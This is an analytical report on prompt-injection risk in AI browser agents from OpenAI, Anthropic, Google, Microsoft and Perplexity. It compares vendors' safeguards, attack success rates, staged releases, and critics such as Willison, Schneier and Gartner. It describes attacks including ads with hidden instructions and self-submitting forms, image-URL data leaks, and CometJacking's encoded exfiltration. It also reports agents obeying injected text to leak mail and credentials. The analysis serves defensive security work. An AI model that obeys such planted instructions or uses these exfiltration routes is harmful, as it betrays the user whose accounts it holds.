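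*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen criminals developing injection tools and advertising them on closed forums. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The advertisements suggest that sellers expect customers, but they don't prove that the tools work.

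If attacks become more frequent as agents become more popular, hijackings will grow faster than use. Suppose the number of tasks in the invented example doubles to 20 million a day, and the share that meet an attack also doubles, to one in 50,000. At the same success rate, there would be two hijackings a day, four times as many as before. To keep the number level, vendors would have to cut the success rate by three-quarters. That is possible, since Anthropic reported a larger drop between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same browser test, but attackers will improve too. A small preview can't show whether hijackings will outpace use, because criminals have little reason to attack an agent with few users.

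The absence of known victims is therefore decent evidence that these agents have not yet caused widespread, obvious damage. It is much weaker evidence about thefts that go unnoticed, or about what will happen when many more people leave an agent running in their mailbox. Vendors could provide better evidence by publishing how many injections their scanners catch per million real tasks and how many hijackings they have confirmed. The first figure would exclude injections the scanners fail to detect, but it would still be more informative than the current guesses.

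## Why do companies say they can launch anyway?

The day after OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published a post about prompt injection. He wrote that OpenAI had extensively tested the agent with attacks, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added overlapping safeguards and new systems to detect and block attacks. But he also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said attackers would spend significant time and resources on it. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes most of the post and welcomes the admission. Two months later, OpenAI predicted that the problem would probably never be fully solved.

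The other vendors concede much the same. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, calls it an "open challenge" in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Microsoft (2025) calls it an "inherent risk" of how language models work, and PPC Land quotes Perplexity's security team describing it as "an unsolved problem across the industry".

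So none of the five defends its launch by claiming to have fixed the flaw. No company sets out its full argument in one place, but their public reasons fit together like this:

1. Agents that act in people's accounts are useful enough to justify some risk.
2. Several layers of defence make the remaining risk tolerable.
3. The company can find and fix attacks faster than criminals can use them.
4. Real use teaches the company things that tests cannot.

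A company can argue for releasing a product with known weaknesses on the grounds that quick fixes and lessons from real use should make it safer. Without that argument, the product's benefits and defences would both have to be good enough on launch day.

### Are the benefits worth the risk?

When it announced its 2025 pilot, Anthropic called browser-using AI "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers. Its staff had used early versions to manage calendars, draft email replies and file routine expense reports. A year later Anthropic added that the extension can reach internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals that Claude can't otherwise connect to. These benefits are believable, but the claim of inevitability is a prediction that somebody will build these agents. It doesn't show that a particular company should release one in a particular month.

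None of the vendors' posts compares the benefit with an expected loss, although a rough comparison is easy to make. If each successful attack costs *L*, the expected loss per task is *q* × *p* × *L*, where *q* and *p* are, as before, the share of tasks that meet an attack and the share of attacks that succeed. With the same invented figures as before (one in 100,000 and 0.5%) and a loss of $5,000 each time, that comes to

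$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.005 \times \$5{,}000 = \$0.00025,$$

or a fortieth of a cent. Almost any task worth delegating is worth more than that. This is arguably a stronger case for launching than the vendors have made themselves, but it needs real values for *q* and *L*, and they haven't published any.

Some people also face much more danger than the average suggests. Suppose attackers are targeting a chief executive, one task in a hundred encounters an attack, and a successful attack would cost $1 million. At the same success rate, the expected loss is $50 a task.

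OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for executives, security teams and others with a lot to protect. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The safeguard is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code enforces the limits regardless of the model's output. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, and several features that could send data out are disabled. Willison (2026) likes the design but quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file can still distort an answer.

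Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode completely, so OpenAI's safest option for the people with the most to lose is to go without the agent.

### Do the layers make the remaining risk tolerable?

Parker gives the most detailed account of a layered defence. Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to buy a T-shirt. A planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, while a classifier scans the same page for injections. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's request. It receives only a description of the action, not the page itself, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Other checks limit the agent to websites relevant to the task and stop it from opening web addresses it has generated itself, which could carry private data to an attacker. The agent also tries to pause for the user before it makes a payment or sends a message.

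This is a sensible design, and an injection meant to make the agent open the user's bank account would have to get past several of these checks. One that steered it to a dishonest seller's T-shirt would probably get through more easily, because the user asked it to buy a T-shirt.

Google launched before it had built the whole design. It planned to keep one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version had only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before tuning them. Parker also writes that Google uses attack success rates to judge each engineering change, but gives no rates. Google is less cautious in its later sales material, where Google Cloud tells business customers that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". That passage doesn't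 mention attacks the critic might miss.

Microsoft focuses more on designing its products to limit the harm from a successful injection. It says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". For example, it blocks known tricks for leaking data, such as making Copilot display an image whose web address contains the stolen text. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, the user has to approve the draft and send it.

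Attackers can sometimes get past several layers of defense in one attack. In January 2025, Aim Labs did this to Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email attack that required no click from the user. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack evaded both the injection classifier and the link filter. Microsoft has kept adding layers, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email security service now blocks injections too. Without that block, hidden text in a message can enter Microsoft's search index, where Copilot may find it while answering an unrelated question.

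OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. ChatGPT's equivalent is Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to an outsider and, if so, blocks the transfer or shows it to the user. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to follow them, and that Safe Url is meant to handle the rest, but it gives no figures for how often either defense works. The only rate in the post is for an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked 50% of the time in testing.

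Anthropic has published the best evidence on how much layered safeguards help, and the benefit depends heavily on the attacks. In the November 2025 test, its new safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against Opus 4.5. Against the professional red-teamers' attacks in 2026, the best safeguards from that November stopped only about one in twenty. The newer safeguards do far better on the same attacks, but nobody yet knows how well they will do against next year's attacks.

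### How low is low enough?

None of the companies has named an attack rate at which it would refuse to launch. Anthropic has come closest. In August 2025, when the rate was 11.2%, it said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before general release and wanted the rate "much closer to zero". In November it called a 1% rate a meaningful risk, and in the same post opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan. By August 2026, it said the results gave it "the confidence" to offer the extension to all paying customers.

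Anthropic did what it said it would, since attack success rates fell a long way before general release. But an outsider can't tell what result would have delayed the launch. OpenAI is vaguer, as it labels certain features "Elevated Risk" and will remove each label once better security has "sufficiently mitigated" the risk, but doesn't say how it will decide that.

A single number would not be enough, because tests change. If Anthropic had promised in 2025 to launch only when the attack success rate was below 2%, Opus 4.5 would have passed the test used that November and failed the next one badly. A useful threshold would also specify the attackers' skill, time and number of attempts, and how serious a successful attack must be to count. Companies could publish such a rule before running the test.

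### Can vendors fix attacks before criminals use them?

OpenAI makes this argument most fully. The December 2025 post that described the resignation letter attack explains the "rapid response loop" behind it:

1. OpenAI trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its injections succeed. This method suits long attacks, where the agent may take dozens or even hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether the attack worked.
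2. The attacking model tests each draft in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft several times.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to resist the attacks that worked, giving priority to those that beat the current version. Its engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and the agent's standing safety instructions.
4. OpenAI releases the new version to users. If it sees criminals using a new technique, it can feed that into the loop as well.

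OpenAI has advantages over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning and seldom have as much computing power. Its attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Willison adds that OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users at once, which should leave a successful attack little time to spread.

The length of that time matters because an attack that hijacks 50 agents a day will have hijacked 50 if OpenAI stops it within a day, and 1,500 if it takes a month. OpenAI also has to notice an attack before it can respond. The post doesn't include how long fixes usually take, how often outsiders find an attack first, or attack success rates from before and after retraining, though OpenAI's later system cards do include rates for injection in general.

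Some security researchers doubt that the loop addresses the real problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He thinks it's reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users until agents have clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

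Perplexity's record somewhat supports the doubters. Before launching Comet, it hired Trail of Bits to attack the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the testers used four techniques to steal a user's Gmail messages. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the work helped the company fix those vulnerabilities before launch. That summer Brave found another one. Perplexity tried to fix that too, but Willison notes that Brave later reported the fixes had failed. Perplexity was right to hire the testers, but fixing the vulnerabilities they found did not protect users from the next attack.

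Google and Microsoft offer less evidence that can be checked. Google can update Chrome automatically and pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Microsoft says that in multiple cases nobody could reproduce manipulations previously reported in Copilot. Both are good signs, but neither shows whether defenders are ahead of attackers.

### What does real use teach?

Anthropic justified its pilot partly by saying that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the malicious text they come across. It now trains Claude on a library of attacks that includes some from real-world monitoring.

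The best public evidence for this argument comes from Perplexity. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They removed duplicates, had three AI models judge each remaining page twice, and kept the pages judged at least four times out of six to contain an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. That left 58,036 pages, six times as many as Khodayari and colleagues found in their much larger survey of the public web. The two studies define injections differently, so the comparison is loose, but an agent in daily use clearly encounters many attacks that researchers can collect.

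The researchers also added categories for fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override a user's preferences, because these were common on real sites. They then trained a small detector on the collection. On pages in HTML, the code behind a web page, it wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra. It was also more accurate overall, though it had the advantage of training on examples from the same collection. Even a 1.35% rate could be a nuisance in practice. If one page in 124,000 carries an injection, as in the public survey, the detector would produce nearly 1,700 false alarms for every real injection. The true number is probably lower, because the clean pages in the test were copies of attacked pages and so were harder to judge than most.

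Companies learn from real use mostly about the attacks people are making now, and these are weak. Chen and colleagues tried the collected injections on seven models, and the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. The researchers then gave an attacking program up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection and revising it based on the agent's responses. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, were harder, and only 7.90% worked on Sonnet 5. The researchers ran the models in a sandbox rather than in their makers' products, and didn't test the newest models. Still, a company that had learned only from the attacks its users met in 2026 would have been poorly prepared for a patient attacker.

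Chen and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent carried out in that year or how many users an injection harmed, so their collection doesn't show how often injection does damage.

### What the companies leave to the user

Every vendor leaves part of the work of staying safe to its customers.

| Company | What it asks of users |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep the agent logged out when possible, give it narrow tasks and check its confirmation requests |
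| Anthropic (2025 pilot) | Start with trusted sites and avoid those with financial, legal or medical information |
| Google | Approve sensitive steps, such as payments, and take responsibility for what the agent does |
| Microsoft | Approve and send Copilot's email drafts; restrict which files it can use |
| Perplexity | Let Comet view the screen, send email, see contacts and change the calendar before using advanced features |

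OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that the industry hasn't "fully addressed" the risks of some network features, but that some users may be comfortable with those risks and should be able to decide for themselves. This is fair if users know what they are accepting. Users can learn from an "Elevated Risk" label that a danger exists, but they also need some idea of how likely it is and what they could lose.

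Willison thinks it is unfair to leave security decisions to almost any user. Stuckey had described one protection, Watch Mode, which would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away from the tab. But when Willison tried Atlas on GitHub and on a banking site, it kept working after he switched to another application. Stuckey compared the situation to the early 2000s, when people had to learn to avoid computer viruses. Willison replied that the average user never really learned, and that phones have done better by tightly restricting what software can do.

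Since then, vendors have made agents that need less supervision. OpenAI has closed Atlas and moved its browsing features into ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). ChatGPT Work and Gemini Spark can run unattended, and Claude in Chrome approves its own actions by default. Anthropic has thus used some of its security gains to give the agent more freedom. That may be a good trade, since people often supervise carelessly, but it gives users less chance to catch a mistake.

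Users' responsibility for the result hasn't shrunk in the same way. Google still tells users on its help page that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task. Who must pay for a loss also depends on the contract and the law, but none of these companies offers in its posts about injection to repay a user whose agent an attacker has hijacked.

If hijackings are as rare as the vendors' case for launching implies, such an offer could be cheap. In the invented example of 10 million tasks a day, losses of $5,000 each added up to about $900,000 a year. A real scheme would cost more because it would also have to deal with false claims and with leaked secrets that are hard to price. But a vendor that promised to cover direct financial losses, even up to a modest limit, would have a reason to measure them, and the promise would give customers better evidence of its confidence than a blog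 post does.

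## What is the security case against these agents?

Vendors justify their launches by pointing to layered defences and quick repairs. Many security researchers object that an agent weakens a protection browsers already had. For thirty years browsers have kept websites apart, so that a malicious page in one tab can't read a bank statement in another. An agent with access to both tabs can pass the statement to the malicious page.

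### The wall between websites

Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. A script, meaning a small program that a page runs in the browser, can read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin, which means their web addresses share the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script on a shop's website can therefore read the shop's other pages but not the user's bank account.

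The policy also applies within a single page. Websites often embed material from elsewhere, such as an advertisement, in a frame. The user sees one page, but the browser stops the two parts from reading each other. In a University of Washington announcement, computer scientist Franziska Roesner recalls that just visiting a bad website in the 1990s could expose someone to an attack, whereas people can now visit almost any site safely.

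These limits apply to scripts, not to users. Users may copy an account number from one tab to another because that is their own choice. A browser agent can do the same on a user's behalf, and the browser cannot determine whether the user or a web page prompted the action.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, explain how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose the attacker places an advertisement on a webmail page:

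1. The advertisement contains hidden instructions for AI agents and a form that submits itself.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads both the emails and the advertisement, follows the instructions, and types its summary into the form.
4. The form sends the summary of the user's mail to the attacker.

Without an agent, the browser's same-origin policy would have stopped the advertisement from reading the mail. With one, the attack fails only if the model ignores the injected instructions or another safeguard blocks it. Protection that ordinary code enforced every time now depends on the agent's defences against injection, which work only most of the time.

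### What the University of Washington found

Roesner and her colleague David Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built web pages about a fictional Alice, each naming different animals she likes. If an agent looking at the main page mentioned horses, which appeared only in an embedded frame, it must have read the frame. They counted an ability as present if the agent showed it even once. When an agent failed or refused, they tried at least three times in fresh chats.

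The table gives their main results and lists the two modes of Atlas separately. For the last column, the researchers told each agent to take any actions specified on the page, and the page had a request to enter text in its form.

| Product | Reads frames from another site | Types into pages for the user | Typed what the page asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
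| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |

The four products that read the frames were also the most useful as agents. Firefox was the most restrictive. Its model received only the main page's text, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot couldn't act on pages, but it could read open tabs from different sites without asking. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could read a password that appeared on screen as dots. Claude could also run its own code inside any page, which the researchers consider the most dangerous ability an agent might have.

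On Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got a page to steal content from a frame embedded in it, and a frame to steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because sensitive sites usually block other sites from embedding them but often embed advertisements themselves. The other three products met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers had no injection that worked on them and didn't try to develop a sophisticated one.

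OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end injection attack. That is a fair point about how easily a criminal could have used the method at the time. But in its BioShocking test, LayerX later used working injections against Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension to take credentials from another site.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. Anthropic and Firefox hadn't replied by publication, despite more than 60 days' notice. The paper lists Perplexity as not having replied either, but the university's announcement says the company declined the report. Microsoft helped fund the work with gifts, and its product was among the more restricted. However, the test pages are public, so anyone can repeat the experiments.

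Kohlbrenner said that "browser agents aren't ready for the public" and that even fairly savvy users shouldn't trust them in a browser that holds their email or bank login, though he added that the products might become ready in time. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' public FAQ is milder, advising people to "proceed with caution" and warning particularly against Claude for Chrome.

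The product results are now old, since OpenAI has closed Atlas and Anthropic has added a check on each action its extension takes. But in June, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same underlying weakness when they tested five agentic browsers and six models for *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. Agents often moved data between sites without the user's authority, sometimes with no attacker involved. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a page in a text box on that page, and the agent might include private material from an embedded frame. Better injection defences would not prevent that mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues also built a guard that asks the user to approve transfers between sites. It stopped every violation in their own tests, which suggests that vendors could fix much of this problem without waiting for a perfect model.

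An agent that could never cross from one site to another would be safer but much less useful. For example, Google describes an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and adds them to a basket on a shopping site. But Google concedes that a hijacked agent with no restrictions creates "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass", meaning a way around the barriers Chrome puts between sites. It therefore limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands a malicious page.

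### Old attacks return

In January 2026, Trail of Bits made a similar argument based on its own security tests. In several agentic browsers, text that the agent read as instructions produced much the same results as two attacks that web engineers spent years defending against. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run inside a site the victim trusts. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in.

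In one test, a user asked for a summary of a malicious page and the agent silently logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own. In another, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page, the agent leaked the names of contacts or parts of other messages. Any site that displays text from strangers carries this risk. Restricting agents to approved sites didn't reliably stop leaks, because the testers could send data out through requests to those sites.

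Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source software underlying Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use an injection to steer the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw and takes over the whole browser. Vendors can install security updates even while prompt injection is unsolved, so a vendor that falls behind on them has little claim to be shipping responsibly.

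The affected vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so Trail of Bits named no products. Readers can't tell which products had the flaws or whether vendors have since fixed them. The firm calls the problems "not insurmountable" and mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It doesn't ask vendors to withdraw their agents.

### Brave and the disputed fix

Brave's reports on Comet, Perplexity's browser, describe a vendor's attempts to repair a known flaw. Brave told Perplexity on 25 July 2025 that a planted Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account. Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the attack appeared to have stopped working. Brave published its findings a week later, then added that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked attacks of this kind.

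Two months later Brave published another attack, which hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. According to PPC Land, a person would miss the words, but software that reads text from screenshots could extract them and pass them to the model.

Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its own agent, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It argued that vendors must have robust defences before they deploy powerful agents, and it proposed four: separating the user's instructions from page content, checking the model's proposed actions against the user's request, requiring the user's involvement in sensitive steps, and keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Brave's head of security, Sahib, says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, but these did not prevent the University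 of Washington's data theft a few months later.

Willison objected that Brave's first proposal assumes a solution to the problem that makes injection possible. He suggested that a company building its own agent should be careful about criticizing others.

His objection is sound, but the same passage in Brave's report warns developers to treat the model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has read the page. The other three defences also don't require the model to recognise every injection. Willison later added that Sahib knew about CaMeL, a research design that Willison considers a credible approach to the problem.

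### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison argues more broadly that agentic browser extensions are probably "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". When Atlas launched, he explained that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Spam that gets past a filter one time in a hundred is a nuisance, but an attacker who finds the one gap in a security system can keep using it. So in his view, more guardrails make an attack harder but don't make the product safe.

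In response to Anthropic's pilot, Willison wrote that he could hardly imagine releasing such agents without protection that was "100% reliable". Anthropic was then reporting an attack success rate of 11.2%. Rates have fallen a long way since, but even a rate of 0.08% fails his standard. He also acknowledged that demand for these tools is significant and said he disliked discouraging people from building them.

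The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly says in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) that AIs "are not ready to be personal assistants". His example is CometJacking, another LayerX attack, in which a link contained instructions for Comet. The agent followed them and collected data from the user's connected Gmail and calendar, encoded it to get past Perplexity's checks, and sent it to the attacker. Schneier calls prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models and thinks solving it will take new fundamental science.

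But the lack of a perfect defence doesn't show how close an imperfect one can get. In a comment under Schneier's post, Keith Douglas points out that a perfect scanner for security flaws is also mathematically impossible, yet people tolerate scanners that make mistakes. Missing an injection can do more harm, though, because the agent may then send the email the attacker wants, whereas a scanner that misses a flaw leaves the website no worse than before.

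The 99% rule makes most sense when attacks take little effort to attempt and one success does serious damage, as with an agent that can read a hospital manager's mailbox. It is less convincing for an agent that compares train times without logging in to anything. Willison seems to agree, since he called Atlas's logged-out mode "very smart" and often uses agents that way. His objection is strongest against agents with access to people's accounts, which are also the most useful ones.

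### Gartner's advice to block

In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner published a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. In it, Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*).

Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’* reports that Gartner defines an AI browser as one that has a sidebar using the developer's AI service to summarise or search pages, and that can complete tasks on websites by itself, especially where the user is logged in. Thurrott's *Gartner* notes that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already fits this definition and that Chrome was heading the same way. Taken literally, Gartner's advice to block AI browsers therefore covers far more than a few new products.

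Prompt injection is only one of Gartner's reasons for urging a pause on AI browser use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the others: confidential data may go to the developer's servers, an agent may book the wrong flight or give a password to a fake site, and employees may have an agent complete their security training for them. Solving prompt injection would leave most of these risks in place. Gartner expects that just understanding the risks will take "years, not months", and says cautious organisations may need to keep AI browsers blocked for longer.

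Under this advice, a company can still approve a browser if it reviews the AI service behind it and finds the security acceptable. Two executives quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* doubt that this is practical, because vendors won't let customers inspect their models and the terms of service can change.

Dennis Xu, who co-wrote the report, clarified his position more than he changed it when he wrote Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* in early 2026. He still advised most organisations to block the browsers for now, then run pilots once the technology becomes more secure. He said those that go ahead should choose staff who understand AI well, give them only low-risk tasks, and prefer tools from suppliers they already trust. For example, a company that keeps its documents with Microsoft might reasonably try Edge's agent.

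### Does a ban drive use out of sight?

Critics of Gartner's advice argue that employees will use the agents anyway, where the security team can't see them. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and recommended assessing each AI service instead. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security expects people to try agents at home and then bring the habit to work on personal devices. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* adds that agents are already built into Microsoft 365, Slack and other office software, which companies can't ban the way they can ban Comet.

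There is some evidence of demand. The security company Cyberhaven found that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with Atlas installed, according to Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*. A Gartner survey found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control*, which promotes tighter controls as the remedy.

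Neither figure shows that a ban makes things worse. A single employee is enough to put a large company in Cyberhaven's 27.7%, and the 69% includes mere suspicions and covers every kind of public AI tool. Testing the critics' claim would require comparing similar companies with and without a ban.

A ban can also reduce risk even if some employees ignore it. Suppose 300 people at a company would use an approved agent, while 60 would secretly use one despite a ban. The ban increases the company's total risk only if secret users run, on average, more than five times the risk of approved ones. That could happen if they choose badly made products and give them full access to their work accounts, but it isn't the obvious outcome. The point about Microsoft 365 is harder to answer, because an employer that blocks Comet but lets Copilot read everyone's mail has dealt with only part of the problem.

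### Never, not yet, or not at work

Some of these critics say "never ship", others say "do not ship yet", and others say "do not use at work". Each conclusion needs different evidence, though people often treat them as the same.

A critic who argues that companies should never ship these agents would have to show that no future design could be safe enough. Willison comes closest to claiming this, but he presents it as a strong expectation, and about agentic browser extensions in particular. The argument can't apply to every possible agent, because agents that commit to a plan before reading anything untrusted can already offer some guarantees.

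Kohlbrenner and Brave argue for waiting. Their case requires only that current products lack protections vendors could reasonably add, and the University of Washington results support it well for the most capable products of early 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want several protections in place first, including separate agents for separate sites, reliable records of where information came from, and sensitive actions that only a real user can take. Vendors could build these, and outsiders could check them. Schneier also says "not ready", but he is waiting for a scientific advance that may never come, so his position could in practice mean never shipping these agents.

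Gartner's advice concerns use at work. An employer can keep an agent away from customers' records without believing that nobody should sell the agent. But blocking it at work doesn't protect people at home, who have no security team to review the product or notice a theft. If the risks are too great for companies with security teams, a vendor needs a good reason to think that a warning label is enough for ordinary customers to manage them.

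## Do limited previews make a launch safer?

Vendors can partly answer critics who say "not yet" by releasing an agent to a few people first. A research preview goes to a small group under an experimental label, so users should expect faults and the vendor can watch closely. A waitlist lets the vendor control how quickly that group grows. A paid tier limits the number of users through price, and an opt-in switch leaves the agent off until someone turns it on.

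Some vendors also cap how much each person can use the agent. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, The Decoder reported a limit of 400 messages a month on the Pro plan and 40 on cheaper plans. 9to5Google (2026) reports a daily limit for Google's auto browse. OpenAI sold extra messages, so its cap probably had more to do with computing costs than with attacks. A cap still reduces exposure to injections because the agent runs fewer tasks.

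### Claude in Chrome, stage by stage

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* and its announcements give an unusually full record of a staged release.

| Date | Who could use it | What the agent gained | Attack success rate announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue while the user is in another tab | None in the release notes |
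| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs; better navigation of Gmail and other sites | None in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; carrying out an approved plan without asking again | 1.4% with Opus 4.5 |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers | Repeating tasks that the user has recorded | None in the release notes |
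| August 2026 | All paying subscribers | Automatic approval of actions by default | 0% to 0.3% on a harder test |

Anthropic took some care with the first 1,000 testers. It asked for "trusted testers" whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it blocked the agent from financial sites. It also wrote that it wanted attack rates much closer to zero before making the extension "more widely available", but three weeks later it gave access to ten times as many people.

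The release notes for those September steps listed new features but no new test results. Tests that Anthropic published in November suggest that the attack success rate had not changed much. With the original safeguards, its adaptive attacker succeeded 10.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5, which became the default model on 29 September, and 11.1% against Haiku 4.5, which replaced it in October. But ten thousand people is still a small group, and Anthropic may have meant a much larger release by "more widely".

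Anthropic's November move from research preview to beta had better support, because the company published the new results and said they had informed the decision. But the 1.4% rate was for Opus 4.5, and users could also choose Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of 2.4%.

Every paying subscriber had been able to use the beta since December 2025, so general availability in August 2026 did not extend access to any new class of customer. It changed the label and how much freedom the agent had by default. Anthropic's strongest evidence therefore arrived about eight months after its widest release. Until then, customers had relied on safeguards that professional red-teamers beat 16.7% of the time in a later test with Opus 4.5.

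Anthropic also made the agent more powerful at almost every stage. A month without trouble among 1,000 people supervising short tasks is weak evidence that unsupervised scheduled tasks are safe. A more cautious vendor would have added users and capabilities at different times, so that it could tell which had caused any new problems.

### How the others did it

| Agent | First release | What followed |
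|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 23 January 2025: Pro subscribers in the US | 17 July 2025: became part of ChatGPT agent, for Pro, Plus and Team; Enterprise and Edu on 8 August |
| Perplexity's Comet | 9 July 2025: subscribers paying $200 a month and some of the waitlist | 2 October 2025: free to everyone; Android in November |
| Atlas agent mode | 21 October 2025: Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | No wider access by March 2026; closed on 9 August 2026 |
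| Google's auto browse | 28 January 2026: AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US | 18 August 2026: Android, for the same subscribers |

Operator, an agent that used its own browser on OpenAI's servers, had the most clearly reasoned preview. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that outside testers had to avoid causing real harm, so their findings might not include the worst cases. OpenAI therefore started with a group small enough to monitor closely. This caution was warranted because the finished model still failed 23% of the time on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. OpenAI judged only one of the failures truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

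OpenAI called Atlas's agent mode a preview in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), but offered it to three tiers of paying customers on the first day instead of starting with a small group. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had already learned from Operator, and *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes building on Operator's controls. But that experience was only a partial guide to Atlas, because Operator worked in a remote browser, while the Atlas agent worked in the browser that held the user's everyday logins.

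OpenAI partly made up for this by restricting what the Atlas agent could do. For example, it couldn't download files or use saved passwords, and users could run it logged out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes up to March 2026 mention no wider access to agent mode. OpenAI then replaced Atlas with a new desktop app. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), the app's browser can log in to accounts and download files. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reports that the app's Work agent is available on every plan, including the free one.

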